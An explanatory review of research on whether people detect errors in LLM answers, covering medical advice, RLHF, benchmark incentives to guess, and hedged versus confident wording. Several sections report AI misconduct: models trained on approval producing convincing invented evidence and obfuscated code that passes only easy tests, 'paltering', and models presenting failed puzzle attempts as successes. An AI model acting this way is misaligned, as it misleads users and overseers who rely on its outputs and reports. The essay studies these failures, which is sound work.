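In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues did not plant errors in the models' answers, so any errors were the models' own. They gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical situations and asked which conditions might be responsible and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge.

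When the researchers gave the models the full descriptions, they named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, which was worse than the control group. The models alone were right about what to do 56.3% of the time, while people using them were right less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

Much of the loss occurred before participants had an answer to check. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with a message that left out important information, and the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of all conversations. The rest occurred when participants chose among the models' suggestions. The models named an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions at the end, of which 38.7% were correct. If everything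 they listed came from the models, they dropped about 44% of the wrong suggestions and 31% of the right ones, only slightly better than dropping suggestions at random.

A user also sees only one conversation. Two participants described the symptoms of the same kind of brain bleed in very similar words. The chatbot correctly told one of them to seek emergency care and told the other to lie down in a dark room. Either reply might have looked reasonable on its own. But one participant tested the chatbot by holding back a symptom and later using it to check the conditions the chatbot had suggested.

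### Why detection rates differ so much

The highest detection rate comes from engineering students. Deutsch and Oca (2026), in *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, showed 38 of them four solutions by OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to problems in mechanics and electromagnetism. Two were wrong, and these were mistakes that the model made by itself. The students rejected 92% of the wrong solutions and 21% of the right ones. (One sentence in the paper has this comparison the wrong way round, but the counts are clear.)

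| Study | Who decided | Asked to judge the answers? | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave, experiment 1 | People solving puzzles | No | 20% | 7% |
| Denecke and Gabarron | General public | Yes | 58% | 14% |
| Agarwal and colleagues, largest set | Laypeople | Yes | about 60% | about 10% |
| Agarwal and colleagues, largest set | People with health degrees | Yes | nearly 80% | about 10% |
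| Deutsch and Oca | Engineering students | Yes | 92% | 21% |

Prior knowledge accounts for part of the spread. The students had taken or were taking a course in at least one of the two subjects, and the problems came from standard tests of basic concepts, so many students could probably work out the answer and compare it with the one they were given. The difference between experts and laypeople in the study by Agarwal and colleagues also suggests that prior knowledge matters, though looking things up contributed to that difference. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to follow wrong advice.

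The engineering students who used AI more tended to judge the solutions less accurately (a correlation of −0.36). This is weak evidence because the study had only 38 students and four problems. It may also be that weaker students use AI more.

The second influence is whether people are asked to judge the answer. In the four rows with high detection rates, the researchers asked directly whether the answer was right. Deutsch and Oca had also asked the students how good they were at detecting AI hallucinations, which must have put them on guard. Shaw and Nave's participants were trying to solve a puzzle, and nobody suggested that the chatbot might be wrong. None of these studies compared people who were asked to judge with people who were given the same material but not asked, so the size of this effect is unknown. The tasks also differed in other ways. For example, Shaw and Nave's wrong answers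 were ones that people already found tempting.

The third is how implausible the error is, which Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) tested more cleanly in *Fakes of Varying Shades*. They had GPT-3.5 write three answers to each of 54 questions: a correct one, one with a subtle fabrication and one with an obvious fabrication. For the question of what colour the sun is when viewed from space, the correct answer was white, the subtle fabrication was "a pale violet hue", and the obvious one was neon green, which the answer described as a closely guarded secret of space agencies. The 419 participants each saw a mixture of the three kinds. They recognised 53% of the obvious fabrications but only 29% of the subtle ones. The people and the questions were the same, so the difference comes from the answers. About half of the participants also saw a warning that answers might be inaccurate, which raised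 both rates a little.

Implausibility may also explain the pattern in the medical replies better than Denecke and Gabarron's own account. They suggest that people find it easier to spot false reassurance about conditions they know to be dangerous, such as chest pain or a child's high fever, than about rashes or heartburn. But people recognised the heartburn reply as wrong most often (77%), and the chest pain reply was one of the two they recognised least often (42%). The heartburn reply called heartburn "never dangerous" and told the user to just ignore it, which sounds wrong even to someone who knows little medicine.

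The other reply with a 42% detection rate attributed a headache with disturbed vision to "probably just eye strain or dehydration" and recommended rest and water. Many people have had headaches for those reasons, and 36% of participants agreed that the advice was accurate. The wrong replies about chest pain and headaches were also the only two of the five with tentative wording. This wording may have made them more believable, but five replies are too few to tell.

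## How training on human approval can make errors harder to spot

People catch implausible errors more often than plausible ones, and training affects which kind a model makes. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to turn a model that has only learned to continue text into an assistant. People rate or compare the model's answers, and a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict their judgments. The language model then writes many more answers, which the reward model scores because paying people to judge them all would cost too much. The training software adjusts the language model to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

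Raters can only reward what looks right to them. Suppose one answer to the loan question explains instalments clearly but gives $261.82, while another gives the correct $281.82 but explains it badly. A rater who doesn't do the calculation will probably prefer the clear answer, and training will then produce more answers like it. This can happen without anyone intending it or the model planning to deceive.

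Write $c$ for the share of answers that are correct, $r$ for the share of correct answers that raters approve, and $w$ for the share of wrong answers that they approve. Their overall approval is

$$A = c\,r + (1-c)\,w$$

Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and raters approve 90% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones, for 65% approval overall. Raising the share of correct answers to 70% would raise approval to 75%. Approval, and therefore the training reward, would rise by the same amount if half the answers were still correct but the wrong ones became convincing enough for raters to approve 60% of them.

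### An experiment with readers and programmers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether training on human approval makes errors harder to spot. They trained two small open models, one for reading comprehension and one for programming, and had people judge outputs from before and after training.

In the reading task, QuALITY, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of nearly 4,000 words and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it separately with two reward models, one built from people's verdicts on such arguments and the other from Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers from two models. In the programming task, APPS, the model wrote Python programs, which counted as correct if they passed all of a problem's official tests, 34 on average. The researchers had too few human verdicts on programs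 to build a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests. People in a pilot study had mostly judged programs by writing two or three simple tests themselves.

The evaluators were 35 experienced readers and 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering. The readers had three minutes per question, while the students had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own test cases. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts. The approval figures below cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

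| Task and source of reward | Wrong outputs approved, before | Wrong outputs approved, after | All verdicts mistaken, before | All verdicts mistaken, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Wen and colleagues summarise this as increases of 24.1% and 18.3% in false approvals, where the figures are percentage points. Evaluators in those two settings approved wrong outputs about 1.6 times as often as before. Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings.

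Evaluators' approval of programs rose by 14.3 points, and their mistaken verdicts rose by 14.4 points. If correctness stayed constant, almost all of the extra approval went to wrong programs. Greater leniency would not explain this, because lenient evaluators would also have approved more of the correct programs. With the reward model built from similar arguments, readers seem to have rejected more right answers than before. They were wrong on 58.5% of questions with two possible answers, which is worse than random guessing.

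### What the convincing errors looked like

Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often had obvious flaws, such as switching which option they defended or citing irrelevant evidence. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. On a question about redirecting money to open-access journals, it supported the wrong option with what looked like a quotation that named economists and gave sums for the British and Australian economies. The evaluator agreed, citing the statistics. In other cases the model selected real fragments of the source passage that seemed to support a wrong answer, so even someone who looked them up could be misled. Few readers could have checked the rest of the evidence, because a passage of that length takes most people about 15 minutes to read.

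Training made errors in the programs harder to spot by making the code harder to read, not by making it more polished. The programs had fewer separately named parts and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied on running tests, which the programs tended to pass. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test that its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The earlier version's program passed 58.3% of the official tests, and its layout was clear enough for evaluators to locate the mistake. Evaluators put at least as much effort into checking the trained model's programs, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540) and writing slightly more tests.

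To check the mechanism, Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often.

### Problems with the training setup

The experiment has not held up well. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reported major bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They fixed the problems in one of the three settings, reran it, and found no evidence for the original claims. In the discussion of *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a LessWrong post about the critique, one reader said an AI model had found that the code truncated inputs, though the reader hadn't checked this. If the model being trained couldn't see whole passages, it often had no way to find the right answer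 and could raise its reward mainly by sounding right. Another reader, who disagreed, said Wen had defended the setup as realistic.

The critique concerns how the researchers trained the models. It doesn't invalidate the human verdicts, because people judged real outputs and approved more of the wrong ones after training. The experiment still shows that optimising a model against an easily gamed score can produce errors that people miss more often. It can't show that ordinary RLHF does this, and the 24- and 18-point figures aren't usable estimates of how commercial training affects chatbots.

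Chandna and colleagues accept the broader claim that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say it has already happened in deployed systems. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) offers some separate support. It found that RLHF increased the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%. In a test called Marketplace, RLHF also increased empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and "paltering", which means using true statements to give a false impression. These results describe what the model wrote but don't show whether people noticed.

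### From no answer to a wrong answer

An older study, *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024), compared many more models. It tested 32 released between 2020 and 2023, with ten from OpenAI's GPT family, ten from Meta's LLaMA family and twelve from the open project BLOOM. The models added numbers of up to 100 digits, solved anagrams, answered geography and science questions, and reformatted information such as schedules. The researchers worded each question 15 ways and classified about 4.2 million responses as correct, incorrect or avoidant, meaning that the response didn't answer the question.

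Larger and more heavily tuned models gave more correct answers, but they also gave more wrong ones because they avoided far fewer questions. GPT-4 avoided almost none. The models didn't reliably avoid harder questions more often, so they kept answering questions that were too hard for them. Even on the easiest questions, no LLaMA model got 60% right.

Zhou and colleagues then asked people, mostly non-experts, to label outputs as correct, incorrect or avoidant, or to say they were unsure. If people reliably caught errors on easy questions, they could at least use the models safely there. The researchers found this to be the case only for easy sums and a wider range of anagrams, which are simple to check. On other tasks, people accepted wrong answers even to questions they considered easy. They recognised when questions were hard but still often marked wrong answers to them as correct.

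Much of the early models' avoidance was rambling text that never answered the question, rather than admissions of ignorance. This was still safer for users in one respect, because a response that doesn't answer the question is an obvious failure. Human approval also can't fully explain the shift from avoidance to wrong answers. The tuned BLOOM models learned to follow instructions from a large collection of tasks, without any human ratings, and they too gave more wrong answers where the untuned versions had given no answer. Training a model always to produce something that looks like an answer may be enough to cause the shift. Zhou and colleagues add that tuning has usually penalised answers that hedge.

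All of these models are now out of date. The study's press release, AlphaGalileo's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, reports that the same problems persisted in OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but those are also 2024 models.

### Why guessing pays

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, offer an explanation that doesn't depend on anyone being fooled. They start with the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Some facts, such as most people's birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model that hasn't seen a particular birthday can't work it out. But it has learned what a birthday looks like, so it can produce any of 364 plausible wrong dates.

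The researchers prove a lower limit on such errors. Under simplifying assumptions, the share of facts that a model gets wrong after this first stage will be at least roughly the share that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning comes from an old statistical method, which holds that when many facts in a sample appear only once, many others are probably missing from it. The result holds even if the training text contains no errors. It doesn't apply to facts such as capital cities, which appear many times.

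Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Of ten widely used benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for declining to answer, and the tenth could score declining lower than an answer with factual errors.

Two hypothetical models can each reliably answer 60 out of 100 questions. The first responds "I don't know" to the remaining 40, while the second guesses and gets 8 of them right.

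| Scoring rule | Declines when unsure | Always guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point if right, 0 otherwise | 60 | 68 |
| Wrong answers also cost 1 point | 60 | 36 |
| Wrong answers also cost 3 points | 60 | −28 |

Under the usual rule, the guesser scores higher despite its 32 wrong answers. If a wrong answer loses $L$ points and declining scores 0, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above $L/(1+L)$. That threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 75% for a penalty of 3. With no penalty, any chance of being right is enough. The researchers want benchmark questions to include the penalty, so that a model's decision to answer can depend on it.

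This shows that guessing raises scores, but not how much of the guessing in real chatbots comes from the tests. Benchmark scores influence models indirectly, when developers use them to choose between training methods and versions. In the follow-up paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 answer each question twice and decline if the two answers disagreed. The published scores imply that its wrong answers fell from 44% to 14% of the questions. But its accuracy also fell, from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the change.

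### Whether newer models decline to answer

The same paper tested models from 2025 on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, many of them obscure. The figures for the first four models below are calculated from its accuracy scores and its scores with a one-point penalty, so rounding may make them wrong by about a point.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, as share of answers given |
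|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 28% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 47% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 45% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 57% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 79% |

The last two rows show how much a developer can change a model's rate of wrong answers. OpenAI's o4-mini and the later GPT-5-mini have similarly little knowledge of this material, but GPT-5-mini gave about a quarter as many wrong answers because it declined so often. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reported a similar contrast, with one model declining 52% of questions and the other 1%. When instructed to make a best guess, GPT-5-mini declined only 1.5% of the questions and was slightly more accurate than o4-mini.

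A model that often declines to answer can still be unreliable when it does answer. Claude Opus 4.5 declined a third of the questions and GPT-5 hardly any, yet the answers they gave were wrong about equally often. Gemini 3 Pro almost never declined, and its answers were the most reliable among the six models because it had more knowledge. Declining does replace some fluent errors with visibly missing answers, which a user can look for elsewhere.

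The four larger models also declined too few questions when wrong answers were penalized more heavily. The researchers offered 75% or 90% credit for declining, which is equivalent to a penalty of 3 or 9 points for a wrong answer. All four models would have scored higher by declining every question.

Newer models do not consistently decline more questions. According to Live in the Future, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy yet on Artificial Analysis' knowledge test in April 2026, 57%, but it answered nearly nine in ten of the remaining questions wrongly instead of declining them. Training can change how often models decline instead of giving a wrong answer. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) gave models partial reward for "I don't know" and found that moderate rewards reduced wrong answers considerably without a severe loss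 of performance, especially in larger models.

### Whether they admit failure

Developers now also train models on tasks that a computer can check, such as maths and code. This removes the reward for persuading a rater, but it doesn't by itself reward honesty about failed attempts. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained a small model 20 times to reach a target number by doing arithmetic with four given numbers. Each run used the same procedure, started from a model that already admitted about 68% of its failures, and rewarded only solving the puzzle.

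The 20 finished models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but the share of failures they admitted varied much more, from 26% to 90%. Ten admitted more than the starting model and ten admitted less, so this training didn't consistently suppress admissions. How often a model admitted failure depended largely on chance. Ten continuations of one half-trained model, which differed only in random sampling, admitted between 11% and 88% of their failures. The original 20 models falsely presented 9% to 28% of their failures as successes. In the remaining failures, they neither admitted failure nor claimed success.

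These were very small models. The spread persisted in models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, but their ability to solve the puzzles also varied more, so the comparison is less clear. Feng and colleagues made admissions more consistent by penalising the model for drifting from its starting behaviour on failed attempts. With this penalty, the smallest models solved fewer puzzles, while the 7-billion-parameter models solved slightly more.

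## How people signal doubt, and what happens when models do

A neighbour who is asked for the monthly payment on a $12,000 loan might say, "Um, two hundred and sixty? I'd check that." The figure is wrong, but the pause, the "um", the rising tone and the advice to check give the listener some warning. A chatbot that answers "$261.82" usually gives no such warning.

### What listeners hear in a hesitant answer

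In *On the Course of Answering Questions* (1993), Smith and Clark asked students factual questions aloud and later had them rate how strongly they felt they would recognise the answer. When the students felt less sure, they took longer to answer and more often said "uh" or "um", raised their pitch at the end, or added a hedge such as "I guess". But when they said "I don't know", a longer pause beforehand went with a stronger feeling that they would recognise the answer.

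Brennan and Williams (1995), in *The Feeling of Another's Knowing*, played recorded answers to listeners, who judged whether the speaker knew the answer. Listeners thought the speaker was less likely to know if an answer came slowly or with a rising tone, and more likely to know if "I don't know" came slowly rather than quickly. So they interpreted the cues in roughly the way speakers produce them.

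These cues show how sure a speaker feels, not whether the speaker is right, and people also hedge for other reasons. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reviews research showing that speakers hedge more with a boss or teacher, out of politeness, and when the consequences are serious. Hedges are also vague. People use and understand "possible" to mean anything from a 17% to an 89% chance.

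Listeners can also rely too heavily on a cue. Colombatto and Fleming (2026), in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, had people watch someone else choose which of two countries had the larger or smaller population and rate how confident that person seemed. They rated faster answers as more confident, but overall they did not rate right answers as significantly more confident than wrong ones. In an experiment on spotting a faint pattern in a noisy image, observers also rated a robot as more confident when it answered faster, and speed affected these ratings even more than their ratings of a person. A chatbot's speed may depend on how busy the servers are, so it may be a poor guide to confidence.

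People like confident advisers. Price and Stone (2004) described two financial advisers who forecast whether shares would rise. One of them gave more extreme probabilities than the record justified, yet most participants preferred him and thought he knew more. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) cites several later studies in which people were more likely to ask for advice when the adviser seemed confident.

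Unfounded confidence can damage a speaker's credibility, but only if somebody finds the mistake. Mock jurors in a study by Tenney and colleagues (2007) found a confident witness more credible until they learned of an error. A witness who had been unsure about the mistaken detail then kept more credibility than one who had been certain of it. Ulmer and colleagues cite this and similar work as evidence that hedged statements generally earn more resilient trust. A chatbot user who never learns of an error has no reason to trust the chatbot less.

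### People and models judge their own performance

People's doubts would be more informative than models' if people were much better at knowing when they are wrong. In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) compared the two on five tasks, typing the questions by hand into ordinary chat interfaces.

Two tasks involved predicting the future. After making their predictions about American football games, 502 people estimated they would get 58.7% right, and they got 60.6%. ChatGPT estimated 67.1% and got 66.4%, while Google's Bard estimated 65.7% and got 56.7%. On nine Oscar categories, people estimated they would get 4.29 right and got 3.65, ChatGPT estimated 5.83 and got 5.20, and Google's Gemini estimated 6.13 and got exactly that.

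In the other three tasks, everyone estimated their score before and after the main round. They identified 20 quick sketches, answered 22 trivia questions that are hard to look up, and answered 30 questions about an unnamed university, such as which sports team had the higher grades. Each trivia and university question had two possible answers. The table gives average scores.

| Task | Who | Forecast | Actual score | Estimate afterwards |
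|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches (20) | People | 13.1 | 12.4 | 12.9 |
| | ChatGPT-4 | 13.2 | 12.5 | 16.1 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 10.0 | 0.9 | 14.4 |
| Trivia (22) | People | 11.2 | 11.5 | 9.7 |
| | GPT-4o | 17.1 | 13.8 | 17.2 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 14.8 | 9.8 | 16.5 |
| | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 14.1 | 16.2 | 15.1 |
| | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 14.8 | 13.2 | 13.7 |
| University (30) | People | 18.0 | 15.5 | 16.7 |
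| | GPT-4o | 22.7 | 16.3 | 22.9 |
| | Gemini Flash 2.0 | 17.8 | 16.7 | 20.2 |
| | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 18.9 | 19.3 | 20.3 |
| | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 18.0 | 14.1 | 17.5 |

In the most striking result, Gemini recognised fewer than one sketch in 20, and its estimate of its own score then rose from 10 to more than 14.

Some models got better at estimating their own scores after a task, and people didn't clearly improve on every task. Carnegie Mellon University's press release, *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, however, reports that only the humans appeared able to adjust their expectations afterwards. Cash and colleagues measured improvement by how far each participant's estimate was from the true score, which counts overestimates and underestimates alike. For people, that distance shrank clearly on the sketches (from 2.95 to 2.36), didn't change significantly on the trivia, and shrank on the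 university questions by an amount that could be chance. On the trivia, people became so pessimistic that their average estimate fell below the score of 11 they could expect from guessing. Claude Haiku improved on both tasks it took, by small but statistically clear amounts. Claude Sonnet improved on one and got worse on the other, and ChatGPT and Gemini never improved.

Everyone also rated their confidence in each answer, which is more useful to someone deciding which answers to check. AUC measures how well those ratings separate right answers from wrong ones, with 0.5 being chance. Within individual people, it averaged 0.83 for sketches, 0.68 for the Oscars, 0.62 for football, 0.57 for the university questions and 0.55 for trivia. People could tell when they didn't recognise a drawing, but on hard trivia their doubts identified errors only slightly better than chance.

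The paper concludes that models may have a slight edge on this measure, winning 10 of 28 comparisons and losing 4. Half of those comparisons pool everyone's ratings, which puts people at a disadvantage because one person may say 70% where another, equally sure, would say 90%. In the 14 comparisons that calculate the AUC separately for each person and each run of a model, the models won 4, lost 4 and tied 6.

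So these people were not much better than the models at recognizing their own errors. But Cash and colleagues asked for a rating after every answer, so nobody had to volunteer doubt, as people often do in conversation and models rarely do. The models also date from 2023 to early 2025, and they differed so much from one another that it is risky to extrapolate to current ones.

### Whether a model's hedges reflect its doubt

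Researchers can measure a model's confidence from what it writes, such as "I'm not sure" or "70%", or from the probabilities it assigns to its words. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication* (2025) attributes some of the conflicting findings about models' self-knowledge to this difference in method.

A model's stated confidence can differ widely from the probability it assigns to its answer. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* tested several models on 2,487 US medical exam questions. When asked for their confidence, all of them consistently gave figures above 80 out of 100, whether they were right or wrong. The probabilities they assigned to their answers were also high, but were significantly more likely to exceed 80% when the answer was right. These probabilities therefore contained some information about errors that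 the stated confidence mostly left out.

A model's expressions of doubt can be accurate but too rare to help much. In *Performance of the Large Language Models*, a test on 237 questions from the Chinese nursing exam, GPT-4o rated its confidence below high on only five answers. Four of those were wrong, but it got 71 questions wrong in total. Someone who checked only those five answers would have missed 67 errors.

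Both of these studies used numbers, and there is less evidence on hedges in words. Ulmer and colleagues analysed hedges and expressions of certainty in five commercial models. The match between wording and correctness ranged from perfect to reversed, where answers worded with more certainty were more often wrong. The wording also depended heavily on the subject and the preceding conversation, so a hedge may partly reflect how people usually write about a topic. The analysis compared wording with correctness, so it doesn't directly show whether the hedges matched the models' internal probabilities.

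Ulmer and colleagues also describe a March 2025 test in which the *Columbia Journalism Review* gave chatbots extracts from news articles and asked them to identify the source. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time, hedged in 7.5% of its responses and never declined to answer. Even if every hedged response was wrong, nearly nine in ten of its wrong answers had no hedge.

### Answers marked as certain

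The best-known figures on how models express certainty and doubt come from *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), by Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (not the Zhou and colleagues who compared 32 models). The study put 284 MMLU questions to nine models from 2023, using 49 different prompts. With an ordinary prompt, the models almost never expressed certainty or doubt. When the prompt asked them to, they did so in about 65% of their answers, and six of the nine expressed certainty significantly more often than doubt.

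Hedged answers were wrong more often than answers marked as certain (68% versus 47%), so the wording gave some indication of accuracy. But a reader who looked up only the hedged answers would still have been misled by almost half of the certain ones.

The researchers then tested how people respond to this wording. They showed 25 people questions about obscure capital cities with only the opening words of a reply, such as "I'm certain it's", and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up later. People chose to rely on the answer nearly 90% of the time when the opening expressed certainty or was plain, such as "The answer is", and about 10% of the time when it was hedged. Since models mostly write plain statements, readers may take most of their answers as confident. However, these participants never saw an answer, so they had little except the wording to judge by.

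Three further groups of 25 people played 50 rounds with full answers and feedback. They gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer and got nothing for looking the answer up instead. When confident wording always came with right answers and hedges with wrong ones, people made the right choice 97% of the time. Real models don't match their wording to their errors this well. The researchers also removed the worst-scoring 20% of participants to exclude careless ones, which raises the figures.

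In the second group, five of the first 20 answers were confidently wrong, and people relied on those 73% of the time. They made the right choice in 76% of the first 20 rounds and 86% of the remaining 30, even though the wording was reliable again in those later rounds. The third group saw five right answers with misplaced hedges, and did worse at first, at 66%, but recovered to 98%. Confident errors seem to harm people's use of the wording for longer than unnecessary hedges do, at least over a short game.

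Human approval may again explain why models express certainty more often than doubt. Zhou and colleagues found that untuned models hedged more often than they expressed certainty, while versions tuned with human feedback expressed certainty more often than they hedged. They also tested a public reward model on the same kind of opening words. It gave plain openings an average score of 4.03, certain ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86.

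The human choices behind such reward models show a weaker version of the pattern. In the preference datasets the researchers examined, hedges appeared in 5.02% of the responses that raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected responses, so raters favoured plain statements over both, and readers then treat plain statements as certain. These counts don't show whether raters disliked the hedges or the answers themselves, and hedged answers were more often wrong in this study's own test.

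The 47% figure is out of date. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, found that GPT-4o was wrong on 11% of the English answers it marked as certain. The error rate was higher in the other languages they tested, reaching 18% in Mandarin.

They also showed bilingual speakers the opening words of answers in English and in French, German or Japanese, with 45 people per language pair. The last column below shows how likely it is that a GPT-4o answer that sounds certain is wrong and the reader relies on it anyway.

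| Language | Readers relied on certain openings | GPT-4o wrong when certain | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66% | 11% | 7% |
| French | 55% | 16% | 9% |
| German | 62% | 15% | 10% |
| Japanese | 79% | 15% | 12% |

The last column multiplies the other two, which assumes readers are no better at spotting a wrong answer than a right one. It also doesn't account for how often each kind of wording occurs. In Japanese, 59% of the expressions GPT-4o used were hedges, so readers would see fewer expressions of certainty. But the same people relied on hedged openings more in Japanese than in English.

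### Hedges on medical answers

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested hedges on complete answers with 404 people in the United States. Participants answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could look anything up. Three of the four groups saw answers from an AI search engine, with explanations and links. These answers came from Microsoft's Copilot, and the researchers chose the questions so that half of Copilot's answers were wrong.

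For one group, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and for another, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems". The researchers assigned the hedges at random, so right and wrong answers were equally likely to have one.

| Group | Agreed with the AI | Correct final answers | Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | Intention to use the AI (1–5) |
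|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.95 | 3.25 |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 3.66 | 2.91 |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.80 | 3.36 |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | – | – |

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement and raised accuracy compared with no hedges. Impersonal hedges moved both in the same direction, but the changes were not statistically significant. Kim and colleagues conclude that the exact wording matters, but their evidence for this is limited, because the two kinds of hedge differed significantly from each other only in their effect on people's intention to use the AI.

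The group without AI did best and was also the fastest, taking 1.57 minutes per question compared with 2.13 for the group that saw AI answers without hedges. We can't conclude much from this about AI search in general, because the assistant was wrong half the time. But 93% of people without the AI reported searching the internet, compared with 19% of those who saw unhedged AI answers.

The questions had only two possible answers, so anyone who rejected a wrong answer got the question right. The next table gives estimates from an exploratory analysis, along with $d'$, which measures how well people told wrong answers from right ones and is calculated from the other two columns.

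| Group and answers shown | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 33% | 12% | 0.8 |
| First-person group, unhedged answers | 44% | 8% | 1.3 |
| First-person group, hedged answers | 52% | 11% | 1.3 |
| Impersonal group, unhedged answers | 33% | 5% | 1.2 |
| Impersonal group, hedged answers | 48% | 17% | 0.9 |

Within each of the last two groups, people rejected more of the hedged answers, both right and wrong, but were no better at telling right from wrong ($d'$ didn't improve). One would expect this from random hedges, unless they prompted people to check. They may have prompted some checking in the first-person group, where people reported searching the internet themselves for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones.

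The first-person group also rejected more of the unhedged wrong answers than the group that saw no hedges at all (44% against 33%). Seeing the AI admit doubt on some questions may have made people more cautious about the rest. Even so, the first-person group followed about half of the wrong answers that began with "I'm not sure" or "I'm not certain".

That is far more than the 10% reliance on hedged openings in the capital-cities experiment. Kim's participants read a full answer with an explanation and sources, which gave them other reasons to believe it. Looking something up also took them time, whereas Zhou's participants only had to say they would do so.

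### A person's hedged mistake and a model's confident one

None of these experiments showed the same readers both a person's hedged wrong answer and a model's confident wrong answer. A direct test would present each wrong answer in four versions, either hedged or confident and attributed to either a person or a model. It would also include right answers to measure false alarms. Of these two factors, Kim and colleagues varied the hedging, and Colombatto and Fleming varied the source.

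Colombatto and Fleming's seven experiments isolate the effect of labelling an agent as a person or a machine. Participants watched two agents whose behaviour followed the same rules, one described as a person and the other as a robot or algorithm. When the task was to spot a faint pattern, people rated the algorithm's confidence at 57 out of 100 and the person's at 48. The gap was smaller on questions about population, at 63 against 59, and there was no overall difference when the task was to recognise emotions in faces. In another experiment, 52 people could revise their choices after receiving advice, and did so more often when it came from an algorithm than from a person.

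The final experiment suggests why. Participants first watched one algorithm that was right 79% of the time and another that was right 54% of the time. When the two later performed equally well, participants still judged the previously more accurate one to be more confident. People seem to perceive more confidence in a source they expect to be competent, so a plain statement from a model may look more certain than the same statement from a person.

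The likely inference is that people's errors are easier to notice, because more of them come with a visible doubt and because readers don't add confidence on account of the source. How much easier is very uncertain. Suppose that a person hedges 60% of their wrong answers and a model hedges 10% (both figures are invented), and that readers respond to a hedge in the same way from either. The share of errors that readers follow then depends on which experiment supplies the response rates:

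| Response rates from | Person's errors followed | Model's errors followed |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, first-person group | 51% | 56% |
| Kim and colleagues, impersonal group | 58% | 66% |
| Zhou and colleagues, opening words only | 42% | 82% |

Estimates of the gap range from 4 to 40 points. The largest comes from people who had almost nothing to judge except the wording, so the two smaller estimates are probably more realistic for full answers.

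Much of the human advantage may also disappear in writing, which has no pauses or rising tones. In Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero's study of health texts, false claims seemed more credible when presented as forum posts than as chatbot conversations, so a human source doesn't always make errors easier to spot. People can also be confidently wrong, as Cash and colleagues' participants were about the university questions.

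### What happens if a model hedges everything

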